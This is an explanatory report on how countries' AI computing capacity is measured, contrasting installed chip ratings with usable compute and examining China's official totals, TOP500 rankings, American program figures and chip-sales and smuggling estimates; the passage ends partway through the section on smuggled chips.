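# Nominal and effective compute in comparisons of national AI capability

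## From installed chips to usable computation

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute", comes from specialized chips that perform vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Governments and research groups compare countries by how much compute each one has. Their figures nearly always describe installed, or nominal, compute, which is the combined peak arithmetic speed of all the AI chips in a country, based on the makers' specifications. Usable, or effective, compute is the arithmetic those chips deliver to real AI work. Chips in a warehouse deliver none, and others deliver less than their rating when they stand idle, restart after a failure or wait for data. Because this shortfall varies from country to country, a ranking by installed compute can put two countries in the wrong order. Evidence about the shortfall is richest for the United States and China.

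### Operations, precision and the H100-equivalent

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A total in FLOP measures an amount of work, such as all the arithmetic used to build one model. FLOP/s, often written FLOPS, measures speed and so describes hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes compute thresholds for AI, distinguishes the two, but official documents sometimes do not. For example, the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a planning guide for governments, gives the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model in operations per second, a unit of speed.

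The total computation a cluster performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that most analysts use as a reference, have a combined peak of about 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or 10 EFLOPS, at 16-bit precision. Running at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64) because small rounding errors accumulate. AI models can use 16 bits (FP16) and increasingly 8 (FP8), and on many AI chips halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. A peak speed is therefore hard to interpret unless its precision is stated. One million H100s have a combined peak speed of about 1,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits and about 2,000 at 8 bits.

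To add up chips of different makes, analysts divide each chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and express the result in H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the research group Epoch AI uses each chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more. On that basis, about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, so the 1.3 million that Epoch AI attributes to two Amazon campuses come to roughly 870,000 H100e. The conversion is less certain for Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese designs. The Ascend 910B is rated at 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the variant, and at twice that for 8-bit operations. For the newer 910C, You et al. found no published 8-bit rating and assumed that it was also twice the 16-bit rating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more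 than 15 million H100e at the dataset's launch, a figure that depends on many such conversions.

An H100e also measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI mostly leaves networking revenue out of its chip estimates, although it regards networking equipment as vital for building clusters. The unit doesn't account for memory either. A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for numbers from memory, so a program that performs few operations for each number it fetches is limited by memory speed, whatever the chip's rated FLOP/s.

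How much this matters depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training, which builds a model from data, can require thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. Inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests, involves many smaller jobs, and their number varies with demand. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but the OECD notes that inference typically uses more in total over a model's lifetime, because developers train a model only a few times and users query it constantly.

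### Having compute and using it

Of the three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), compute is the easiest for governments to see and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be withheld from users, chip capacity can be quantified, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in chip production. States therefore subsidize compute at home and restrict its sale to rivals, and both policies call for comparisons between countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports that Europe and North America have 60 per cent of installed servers and 17 per cent of the world's population, but this comparison does not measure how the servers are used.

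In the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, the economist Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia, wrote that no government leader could say how much AI compute their country had, how that compared with other nations, or whether it was enough. The forty national AI plans they examined averaged 23,202 words, of which 269 dealt with compute. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the call for more attention to compute. But the article also warns against simply buying more, because a nation may acquire the capacity but lack the skills and surrounding industry to use it, in which case further public spending may bring no further public benefit.

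Strier also co-chaired the OECD expert group behind the 2023 blueprint, which takes up the same three questions and divides a national compute plan into capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity covers the compute that exists and what the country needs, and includes the question of whether existing compute differs from available compute. Effectiveness covers people, policy, innovation and access. The OECD warns that a country without skilled staff can use even state-of-the-art infrastructure badly. Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability, including whether the national grid can power the planned machines.

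The blueprint names causes of the gap but does not try to measure it. Few organizations could have supplied the data. Only 27 per cent of the 118 respondents to the OECD's survey said that they measured their AI compute capacity, and 31 per cent said that they did not measure it at all. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Sastry and colleagues that computational power is easy to measure, report and verify. The claim holds for a chip's rating, or for the operations in one training run that a developer has logged, but no country has comparable records for all of its chips.

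A national total also needs to specify whether it counts the chips located in a country or the chips its companies control, because the two figures can differ widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers abroad can rent it through the cloud. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. The calculation below works whether chips are counted by location or by control, provided that every term counts them the same way.

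### The factors between installed and usable compute

The gap breaks down into four shares, each between zero and one:

> usable compute = installed peak × powered share × occupied share × productive-time share × MFU

The powered share is the share of owned chips that are installed, connected to power and cooled. It falls below one whenever chips arrive before the buildings or electricity they need. Sales data do not show this shortfall, because a sold chip may not yet be running in a customer's data centre, as You and colleagues caution about AMD's chips.

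The occupied share is the share of powered chip-time assigned to a job. It depends on demand, access, and how well the operator fits jobs of different sizes onto the machines.

The productive-time share is the share of a job's running time that is not lost to failures, restarts and waiting. Training programs periodically save their progress in files called checkpoints. When a chip fails, the job restarts from the last checkpoint, and any computation done since then is lost.

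Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic a model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Software quality, memory speed and communication between chips affect it.

In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) at Google use nearly the same calculation for the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, multiplying three ratios. Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time which yields progress saved in a checkpoint. Program goodput is the time the model's arithmetic would take at peak speed divided by the time it actually took. These correspond closely to the occupied share, the productive-time share and MFU. There is no powered share, because the calculation starts from a fleet that is already running.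 Scheduling goodput was above 95 per cent for jobs of every size, but this figure covers one company's internal workloads and does not indicate what a whole country achieves.

Such a product is exact because the numerator of each ratio is the denominator of the next. In Google's version, the numerator of scheduling goodput is the denominator of runtime goodput, so the intermediate quantities cancel. National averages from unrelated surveys do not cancel in this way, so their product can be wrong. Suppose half of a country's chips are 90 per cent occupied and reach an MFU of 0.5, while the other half are 10 per cent occupied and reach 0.1. The simple averages are 0.5 and 0.3, and their product is 0.15. The true figure is 0.23, because most of the occupied chips are in the more efficient half.

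The word "utilization" causes more mistakes than the arithmetic does, since writers apply it to the occupied share, the productive-time share and MFU alike. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, an analysis for the data-centre body Uptime Institute, separates three measurements that operators report under the name:

- The share of time a server does useful work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts this at 75 to 85 per cent for servers with AI chips.
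- The reading from the chip maker's monitoring tool, which shows how many of a chip's processing units are active. It can stand at 100 per cent while the chip moves data and computes nothing, so it matches none of the four factors.
- MFU, which even well-optimized models bring only to between 35 and 45 per cent.

Multiplying the server figure by MFU gives 26 to 38 per cent of peak. The server figure already reflects both the occupied share and the productive-time share, because gaps between projects and interruptions within them both lower it. An analyst who also applied a separate occupied share would subtract the same idle hours twice.

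Communication delays can also be counted twice. When chips wait for data from one another, computation slows and measured MFU drops, so applying a separate "network penalty" to that MFU counts the delay again. Failures are counted twice if someone computes MFU over the whole calendar length of a run, including breakdowns, and then multiplies it by the share of time that was productive. The MFU and the installed total also have to refer to peak performance at the same numerical precision, because a job that reaches 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak reaches only 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

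### Two invented countries

Country A has chips worth 1 million H100e, and Country B has twice as many. All the values are invented.

| | Country A | Country B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed peak (H100e) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.50 |
| Powered share | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Occupied share | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
| Productive-time share | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| MFU | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
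| Usable compute (H100e) | 259,200 | 107,100 | 2.42 |

The first step removes 600,000 H100e from Country B's total because those chips have no power. Of the remaining 1.4 million, 420,000 are running a job at any moment, and 357,000 are making progress. Together they deliver as much arithmetic as 107,100 H100s at full speed. Country A, with half the chips, ends with about 259,000, nearly two and a half times as much usable compute.

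Most of the reversal comes from the occupied share. If Country B kept as large a share of its powered chips occupied as Country A does, it would have about 286,000 H100e of usable compute and regain the lead without buying more chips. At its present efficiency, it would have to increase its stock from 2 million H100e to about 4.8 million to match Country A. In a working paper on American AI investment, Benedict Amissah-Ocran makes the general point that higher utilization can substitute for dollars spent on new capacity.

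Multiplying the factors also compounds their errors. If each of Country A's four factors were actually a fifth lower than in the table, its usable compute would be about 106,000 H100e, and it would no longer have the lead. Real estimates of these factors are seldom accurate to within a fifth.

### The largest single job

The product leaves out one limit, which is that a training run has to fit within one cluster because its chips exchange data continuously. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. In a note to its comparison of national supercomputer totals, the OECD warns that ten machines are not equivalent to one large machine with the same total speed, because a workload cannot run across several of them. Sastry and colleagues say that the parts of a cluster may be far apart, but that operators usually concentrate them in large data centres to keep down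 the cost of communication.

The largest job a country can run in a given time therefore depends on its best cluster:

> largest job = peak of the largest cluster × productive-time share × MFU × time

Suppose Country A has spread its chips over clusters of 20,000 H100e, while Country B, despite its idle hardware, has one cluster of 200,000. If each country gives a whole cluster to a training run and the shares in the table apply, Country A delivers 7,200 H100e to its run and Country B delivers 51,000. Country B can then put about seven times as much computation into one model in the same number of days. Country A can still answer more user requests, because inference is easy to divide among separate sites.

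### The other meaning of effective compute

AI researchers often use "effective compute" in a different sense, to mean physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown used an early version in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, had fallen 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold (300,000 × 25) over that period. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines the term as the extra training compute a developer would need to reach the same performance without the better algorithms.

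Usable compute and algorithmic efficiency are different quantities. Hernandez and Brown measure algorithmic efficiency by counting the operations a model needs, and they explicitly exclude gains from better chip utilization and lower precision. Doubling MFU therefore doubles usable compute without changing algorithmic efficiency. If engineers instead find a method that needs half the operations and runs at the same MFU, algorithmic efficiency doubles and usable compute stays the same.

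Amissah-Ocran multiplies installed capacity, fleet utilization and MFU by a fourth term, algorithmic efficiency. That suits a paper about the AI capability a dollar buys, but it is a poor choice for comparing countries because algorithmic efficiency has no single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm's gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the result the old one reached with C. The gain could serve as a multiplier if f were constant, but in their experiments it varied. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times less at a more demanding one. The models were small, and the figures for large scales are extrapolations, but a gap that widens even over that short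 range rules out a fixed factor. Gundlach and colleagues also show that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

A multiplier of this kind would also count size twice, since a country with bigger training runs would get a higher factor from the same published method. Algorithms also spread across borders. Sastry and colleagues class them, along with data and trained models, as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others, whereas a chip serves one owner in one place.

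Because usable compute leaves out algorithms, it does not predict the quality of a country's models, and the two can even move in opposite directions. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, activate only part of the network for each input. Gundlach and colleagues, citing earlier literature, credit this design with a twofold saving in compute. But these models are harder to run efficiently across many chips, so a developer that adopts them may get a better model while its MFU, and therefore its usable compute, falls.

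## What official capacity totals and supercomputer rankings count

Installed peak, the first term of the calculation, usually comes from one of two public sources. A government total adds up the rated speeds of AI chips in many data centres. The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks individual machines by measured speed. China now announces a national total every quarter, but the United States has none, so writers who compare the two countries sometimes divide one kind of figure by the other.

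### How China compiles its total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reports the country's "intelligent computing" (智能算力) capacity, its term for computing done by AI chips rather than general-purpose processors. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) shows how officials collect the underlying data. In January 2025, it instructed operators in Shanghai to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the register left out centres below about 250 kilowatts.

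A broader survey followed in April, on the orders of three national agencies. The commission's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) required companies to report their computing capacity, the number of chips, the proportion made in China and the share of racks in use, for centres that were built, under construction or planned. Each company was mainly responsible for its own answers and could not normally change them afterwards. The commission promised to trace bad data back to its source, but an operator could complete the form from purchase records and specifications, without measuring what the machines did.

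MIIT announces the resulting totals at press conferences, usually in a single sentence, without saying whether it counts chips that do not yet have power or how it treats partly built centres. The Shanghai survey covered facilities in the city regardless of who owned them, so a national total compiled the same way would leave out the chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

Officials also lack live data on some of the capacity they count. According to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a unified, real-time database covered 70 per cent of China's compute. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that a national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS of their capacity, about 7 per cent of the intelligent-computing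 total at the end of 2025. Owners can assign work to their own machines, so the other 93 per cent is not necessarily idle.

### From 788 to 2,592 EFLOPS

The official total more than tripled in fifteen months.

| End of | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | Precision stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | | FP16 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | 266 | |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | none |
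| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | none |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | none |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | | none |

*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, states the numerical precision of the June 2025 figure. ITHome gives the same precision for June 2026. The totals for December, March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and September (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026) have no stated precision.

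The published growth rates suggest that the precision stayed the same. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports growth of 177 per cent over the year to June 2026, which implies a starting point of 789 EFLOPS, almost exactly the earlier FP16 figure. Zhou and Zhao report growth of 146 per cent for the year to September, which implies 1,054 EFLOPS a year earlier, a figure between the June and December totals.

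The total's scope is harder to check. The total rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, and the 536 EFLOPS added then was nearly twice the increase in either of the next two quarters. Several large clusters may have opened at once. Officials may also have counted existing centres for the first time, since operators had to complete the previous year's register in mid-January, when officials would have been preparing a year-end total. Without a published list of facilities, outsiders cannot distinguish new construction from better coverage, and the 177 per cent figure may include both.

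The target of 9,800 EFLOPS comes from the ministry's plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The target looks modest compared with recent growth rates. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach about 9,500 by the end of 2030. The plan lists the target in one row of a table and doesn't state the numerical precision. If officials switched to 8-bit ratings in the meantime, as much of the industry has, the reported total would roughly double even if no chips were added.

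### 90 EFLOPS or 725

The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* puts China's total computing power in 2024 at 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 EFLOPS, or 32 per cent, was intelligent computing. Gu reported that the market-research company IDC and the server maker Inspur put intelligent computing that year at 725.3 EFLOPS, eight times the survey's figure for intelligent computing.

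Differences in precision probably explain most of the gap. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the 280 EFLOPS as FP32, or 32-bit arithmetic, and the 90 is part of that total. IDC's figure makes sense only at a lower precision, because it is just below the 788 EFLOPS at FP16 that China reported for the middle of 2025. AI chips have special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, so moving from 32 to 16 bits can much more than double a chip's rating. Nvidia rates its older V100 at about 16 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and 125 trillion 16-bit ones, a ratio of about eight, compared with about fifteen for the H100.

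The two official figures are not directly comparable, and treating them as one series would imply that China's AI computing grew almost ninefold in the first half of 2025. Measuring progress against targets can lead to the same mistake. The government's 2023 action plan, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35 per cent of it intelligent computing, which comes to 105 EFLOPS. The ministry later reported 1,590 EFLOPS, about fifteen times as much, but China did not exceed its target by that margin, although it did build quickly.

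The two estimates for 2024 may also differ in scope. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) puts the 2023 total at 230 EFLOPS when counting the data centres in China and at 435 EFLOPS when counting the servers shipped over six years. The second count includes servers in company offices and small server rooms, and some that are not yet installed or no longer in service. IDC tracks server sales, so its total probably resembles the second count, whereas the survey's chart refers to computing centres. The survey had 14,400 respondents, but a footnote attributes the 280 EFLOPS figure to the website of a government conference, so the sample size doesn't make that figure more reliable.

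IDC's forecasts are lower than the official totals, though at the same precision they should be higher if IDC's scope is indeed wider. IDC (2025) expected 1,037 EFLOPS in 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official series was about 50 per cent above IDC's forecast for that year at the end of 2025, and had nearly reached the 2028 figure by September 2026. Either companies built much faster than IDC expected, or the ministry now counts more capacity than data centres used to report.

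City figures have the same problems. Shenzhen's plan for 2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, sets targets of 14 EFLOPS for general computing at FP32, 25 for intelligent computing at FP16 and 2 for supercomputing at FP64. Adding these to get 41 EFLOPS would not give the city's computing speed at any precision. CAICT was reporting more than 62 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for Shenzhen by March 2025, including centres still under construction.

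### Converting the total into H100s

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second (TFLOP/s), so the official total for June 2026 converts as follows:

> 2,185 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.2 million H100e

The same division gives about 0.8 million H100e for June 2025, 2.6 million for September 2026 and 9.9 million for the 2030 target. Converting at 8-bit precision would give similar results, because both numbers in the division would roughly double.

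The 989 TFLOP/s is the chip's "dense" rating, which applies when it carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s for models with structured sparsity, in which half of the values are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip can skip them. Developers seldom train large models that way, but the doubled number is prominent on Nvidia's specification sheets, and an operator could easily copy it into a survey form. If every operator did so, the 2,185 EFLOPS would represent only 1.1 million H100e. The count is unlikely to be that low, because many chips have no sparse rating. If doubled ratings accounted for half of the total, it would represent about 1.7 million H100e.

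The official announcements do not make clear which rating operators use, and only an independent count of chips can show whether China has 2.2 million H100e. Even if it does, that figure is installed compute. Multiplying it by the 71.4 per cent "overall utilization rate" in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) would not give usable compute, because the Chinese term refers to the share of racks that are filled.

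### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 supercomputer ranking has appeared twice a year since 1993. Owners choose whether to enter their machines, and each machine entered has to run High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit arithmetic. The score is the speed the machine sustains on that problem, so it is closer to a measure of use than a national capacity total is. However, few AI developers need to run this kind of task.

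In June 2026 LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 ranking since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a score of 2.198 EFLOPS, about 80 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak of 2.736 EFLOPS. The American machine El Capitan came second with 1.809 EFLOPS. LineShine uses only custom Chinese general-purpose processors, with no separate AI chips.

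Other benchmarks give very different results for the same machines. On HPCG, which resembles scientific programs that move a lot of data, LineShine reached 0.022 EFLOPS, the best result in the world but less than 1 per cent of its peak. On HPL-MxP, which lets machines do much of the work at lower precision, LineShine reached 7.92 EFLOPS and El Capitan 16.7. El Capitan, the second-placed machine, was thus about twice as fast as first-placed LineShine at the lower-precision arithmetic that matters more for AI.

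LineShine's measured mixed-precision speed is about equal to the combined 16-bit peak of 8,000 H100s. Measured and peak speeds are not strictly comparable, but the order of magnitude is clear. Epoch AI attributes roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents to two Amazon campuses, about a hundred times as much. LineShine's first place on the TOP500 shows that China can design processors and link them into a very large scientific machine, but it says little about the country's capacity to train or run AI models.

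The list is also a poor guide to how many large machines a country has. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, told the *South China Morning Post* in 2023 that China probably had more of the world's fastest supercomputers than it disclosed. He said Chinese institutions had once entered enthusiastically but stopped submitting their most advanced systems as political tensions rose and the United States tightened export controls. Chinese entries remained few after LineShine joined the list. In November 2026, China had the fastest machine but only 18 systems, which placed it seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

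Most of the large American machines near the top of the TOP500 list belong to government laboratories. In June 2026, the only American commercial cloud system in the top ten was Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s and ranked seventh. The other giant clusters that technology companies use for AI were absent from the top ten. Their owners have little reason to enter them, since running the Linpack benchmark would take chips away from paying work to measure 64-bit arithmetic that their customers rarely use.

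### The claim that China has 6,000 times more

In April 2026 a *South China Morning Post* article, which ran in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the performance of Chinese machines on the TOP500. It raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than China's public reports suggested, even though a vice-minister had just publicly presented the 1,882 EFLOPS figure to journalists.

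A ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list had a combined score of about 0.31 EFLOPS. That score is for 64-bit arithmetic, while the ministry's total almost certainly refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The article noted that the two were not directly comparable and estimated that the national total would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS for 64-bit arithmetic. That would reduce the ratio to between about 380 and 730.

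Even that adjustment is only approximate, because no single factor converts 16-bit speed into 64-bit speed. On the June 2026 list, the mixed-precision score was 3.6 times the HPL score for LineShine, 9.2 times for El Capitan and 24.4 times for SoftBank's CHIE-4. AI chips often have little 64-bit hardware, so a country could have enormous AI capacity but a modest HPL total. The comparison also sets theoretical peaks against measured results. LineShine reached 80 per cent of its peak, which suggests that this difference matters much less than numerical precision.

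The rest of the ratio reflects which machines each source includes. The official total covers computing centres across the country, while the ranking covered at most a few dozen Chinese supercomputers, at a time when China was withholding its best. Two months after the article appeared, LineShine added 2.198 EFLOPS to China's total on the list. If it had been listed in April, the same division would have given about 750 instead of 6,000, although China's AI capacity would have been practically the same.

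The method would also produce a "dark pool" for the United States. The Star cites estimates that the country has 50 to 75 per cent of world capacity. Half of Epoch AI's world total of 15 million H100e is about 7,400 EFLOPS at FP16, nearly 1,600 times the combined Linpack score of the four fastest American machines on the June 2026 list. Adding the other American entries would lower the ratio, but it would remain far above one.

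### The missing American total

The United States has no official series like China's. The Star explains that private companies own most American infrastructure and measure it by different standards. Official American figures therefore tend to cover particular programmes, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. The National Science Foundation and the White House science office launched the pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing.

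CSET estimated the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 EFLOPS. It converted the ratings of six computing resources to FP16, excluded gains from sparsity and assumed full utilization, so its figure is more clearly defined than any in the Chinese series. CSET equated the total with roughly 5,000 H100s, but at 989 TFLOP/s per chip it would be about 3,800. The 5,000 figure matches the slower plug-in card version of the H100, which Nvidia rates at about 756 TFLOP/s. Measured against that version, China's 2,185 EFLOPS would be 2.9 million H100e instead of 2.2 million, so a conversion needs to specify the chip version as well as the precision.

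The NAIRR figure greatly understates American capacity. CSET cited assessments that Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s, about thirty times the pilot's total by CSET's conversion. The Summit supercomputer, which supplied 87.5 per cent of the pilot's capacity, was due to close in October 2024, which would leave less than 0.5 EFLOPS from the original machines.

Unlike most official sources, CSET estimated how much computing AI researchers would actually receive. Most of the machines also served other sciences, and AI projects got only limited hours on them. The hours that CSET could assign to particular machines came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even assuming that the chips ran at peak speed. All the machines together, at their full 3.77 EFLOPS, would produce that much in less than ten days. CSET calculated that training GPT-4 would take 64 days if one project had every machine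 to itself at full speed. At 40 per cent of peak, a good result for a large training run, it would take 160 days.

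## Counting chips by country

China's official total for June 2026 converts to about 2.2 million H100e if operators reported the right ratings. Analysts can check that figure with an estimate based on manufacturers' sales, and the same method gives totals for the United States. They also have to decide which country a chip belongs to, which is not obvious when an American company owns it, a Chinese company rents it and it is installed in Malaysia.

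### From sales records to a national stock

For each chip model and year of sale, an analyst multiplies four numbers, then adds up the results:

> national stock = sum of (chips sold × H100e per chip × country's share × share still working)

Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI often estimates the number by dividing revenue by average price. AMD, for example, disclosed $390 million of sales in 2025 for the MI308X, a chip it makes for the Chinese market. At $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips. Each has about two-thirds of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so they equal roughly 21,500 H100e.

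Assigning chips to buyers is harder, because Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It then corrects for price, since big customers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

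> (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50 per cent and d between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Microsoft's 21 per cent share of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22 per cent of the chips. Bookkeeping errors can matter more than this correction. Epoch AI (2026) revised its ownership data in April after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The error had added around 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the world total.

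Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its first customer, often a server maker, and the final buyer may need weeks or months more to get a cluster running. Politics can lengthen the delay. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so a count based on sales could add about 600,000 H100e to China's total while the chips sit in storage.

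Few counts subtract failed or retired chips. The resulting error is small when a country's purchases are growing quickly, because most of its chips are new, and larger when purchases have stalled. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a hypothetical tenth of all working chips failed each year, a stock growing at that pace would still have about 94 per cent of its cumulative total in working order, while a country that had bought the same amount in each of four years would have 86 per cent.

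### China's 2.8 million H100e

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applied this kind of count to China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added four sources of compute:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
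| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count, because the sellers are public companies. They amount to nearly 2 million chips but only 460,000 H100e. Three-quarters of the chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits and which count for about 0.15 H100e each. The 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies bought before the limits tightened in October 2023 contribute half as much compute as the 1.5 million H20s.

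Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs. Nine smaller makers supply the rest. The largest of them, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips. That is 72 per cent as many chips as the 910Cs, but they provide only 14 per cent as much computing power. The compute figures use peak ratings, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach them.

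ChinaTalk got its overall range of 1.75 to 4.8 million by adding up the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. That would be a true 90 per cent range only if all four errors went in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million. A companion ChinaTalk article that worked from the demand for compute also arrived at about 2.8 million.

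Without rentals, the chip count comes to 1.8 million H100e on Chinese soil. China's officially reported capacity at FP16 converts to 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025 and 1.9 million for March 2026. The match suggests that operators mostly report dense ratings. If they had all used the doubled sparse ratings, the March figure would represent only about 950,000 H100e, less than the 1.15 million total of ChinaTalk's three lower bounds for the mainland. The two totals don't cover quite the same chips, since the official one may leave out small computing centres and the chip count includes hardware still in boxes.

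### Smuggled chips

Export controls made chip smuggling profitable, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the first systematic estimate of its scale. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for single cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS combined this with other evidence to estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

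ChinaTalk converted that median to 140,000 H100e, assuming that smugglers concentrate on the best chips. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimated a median of 312,000 H100e with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of results. This was 30 per cent higher than its earlier estimate of 240,000, which it revised after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia hardware worth about $2.5 billion.

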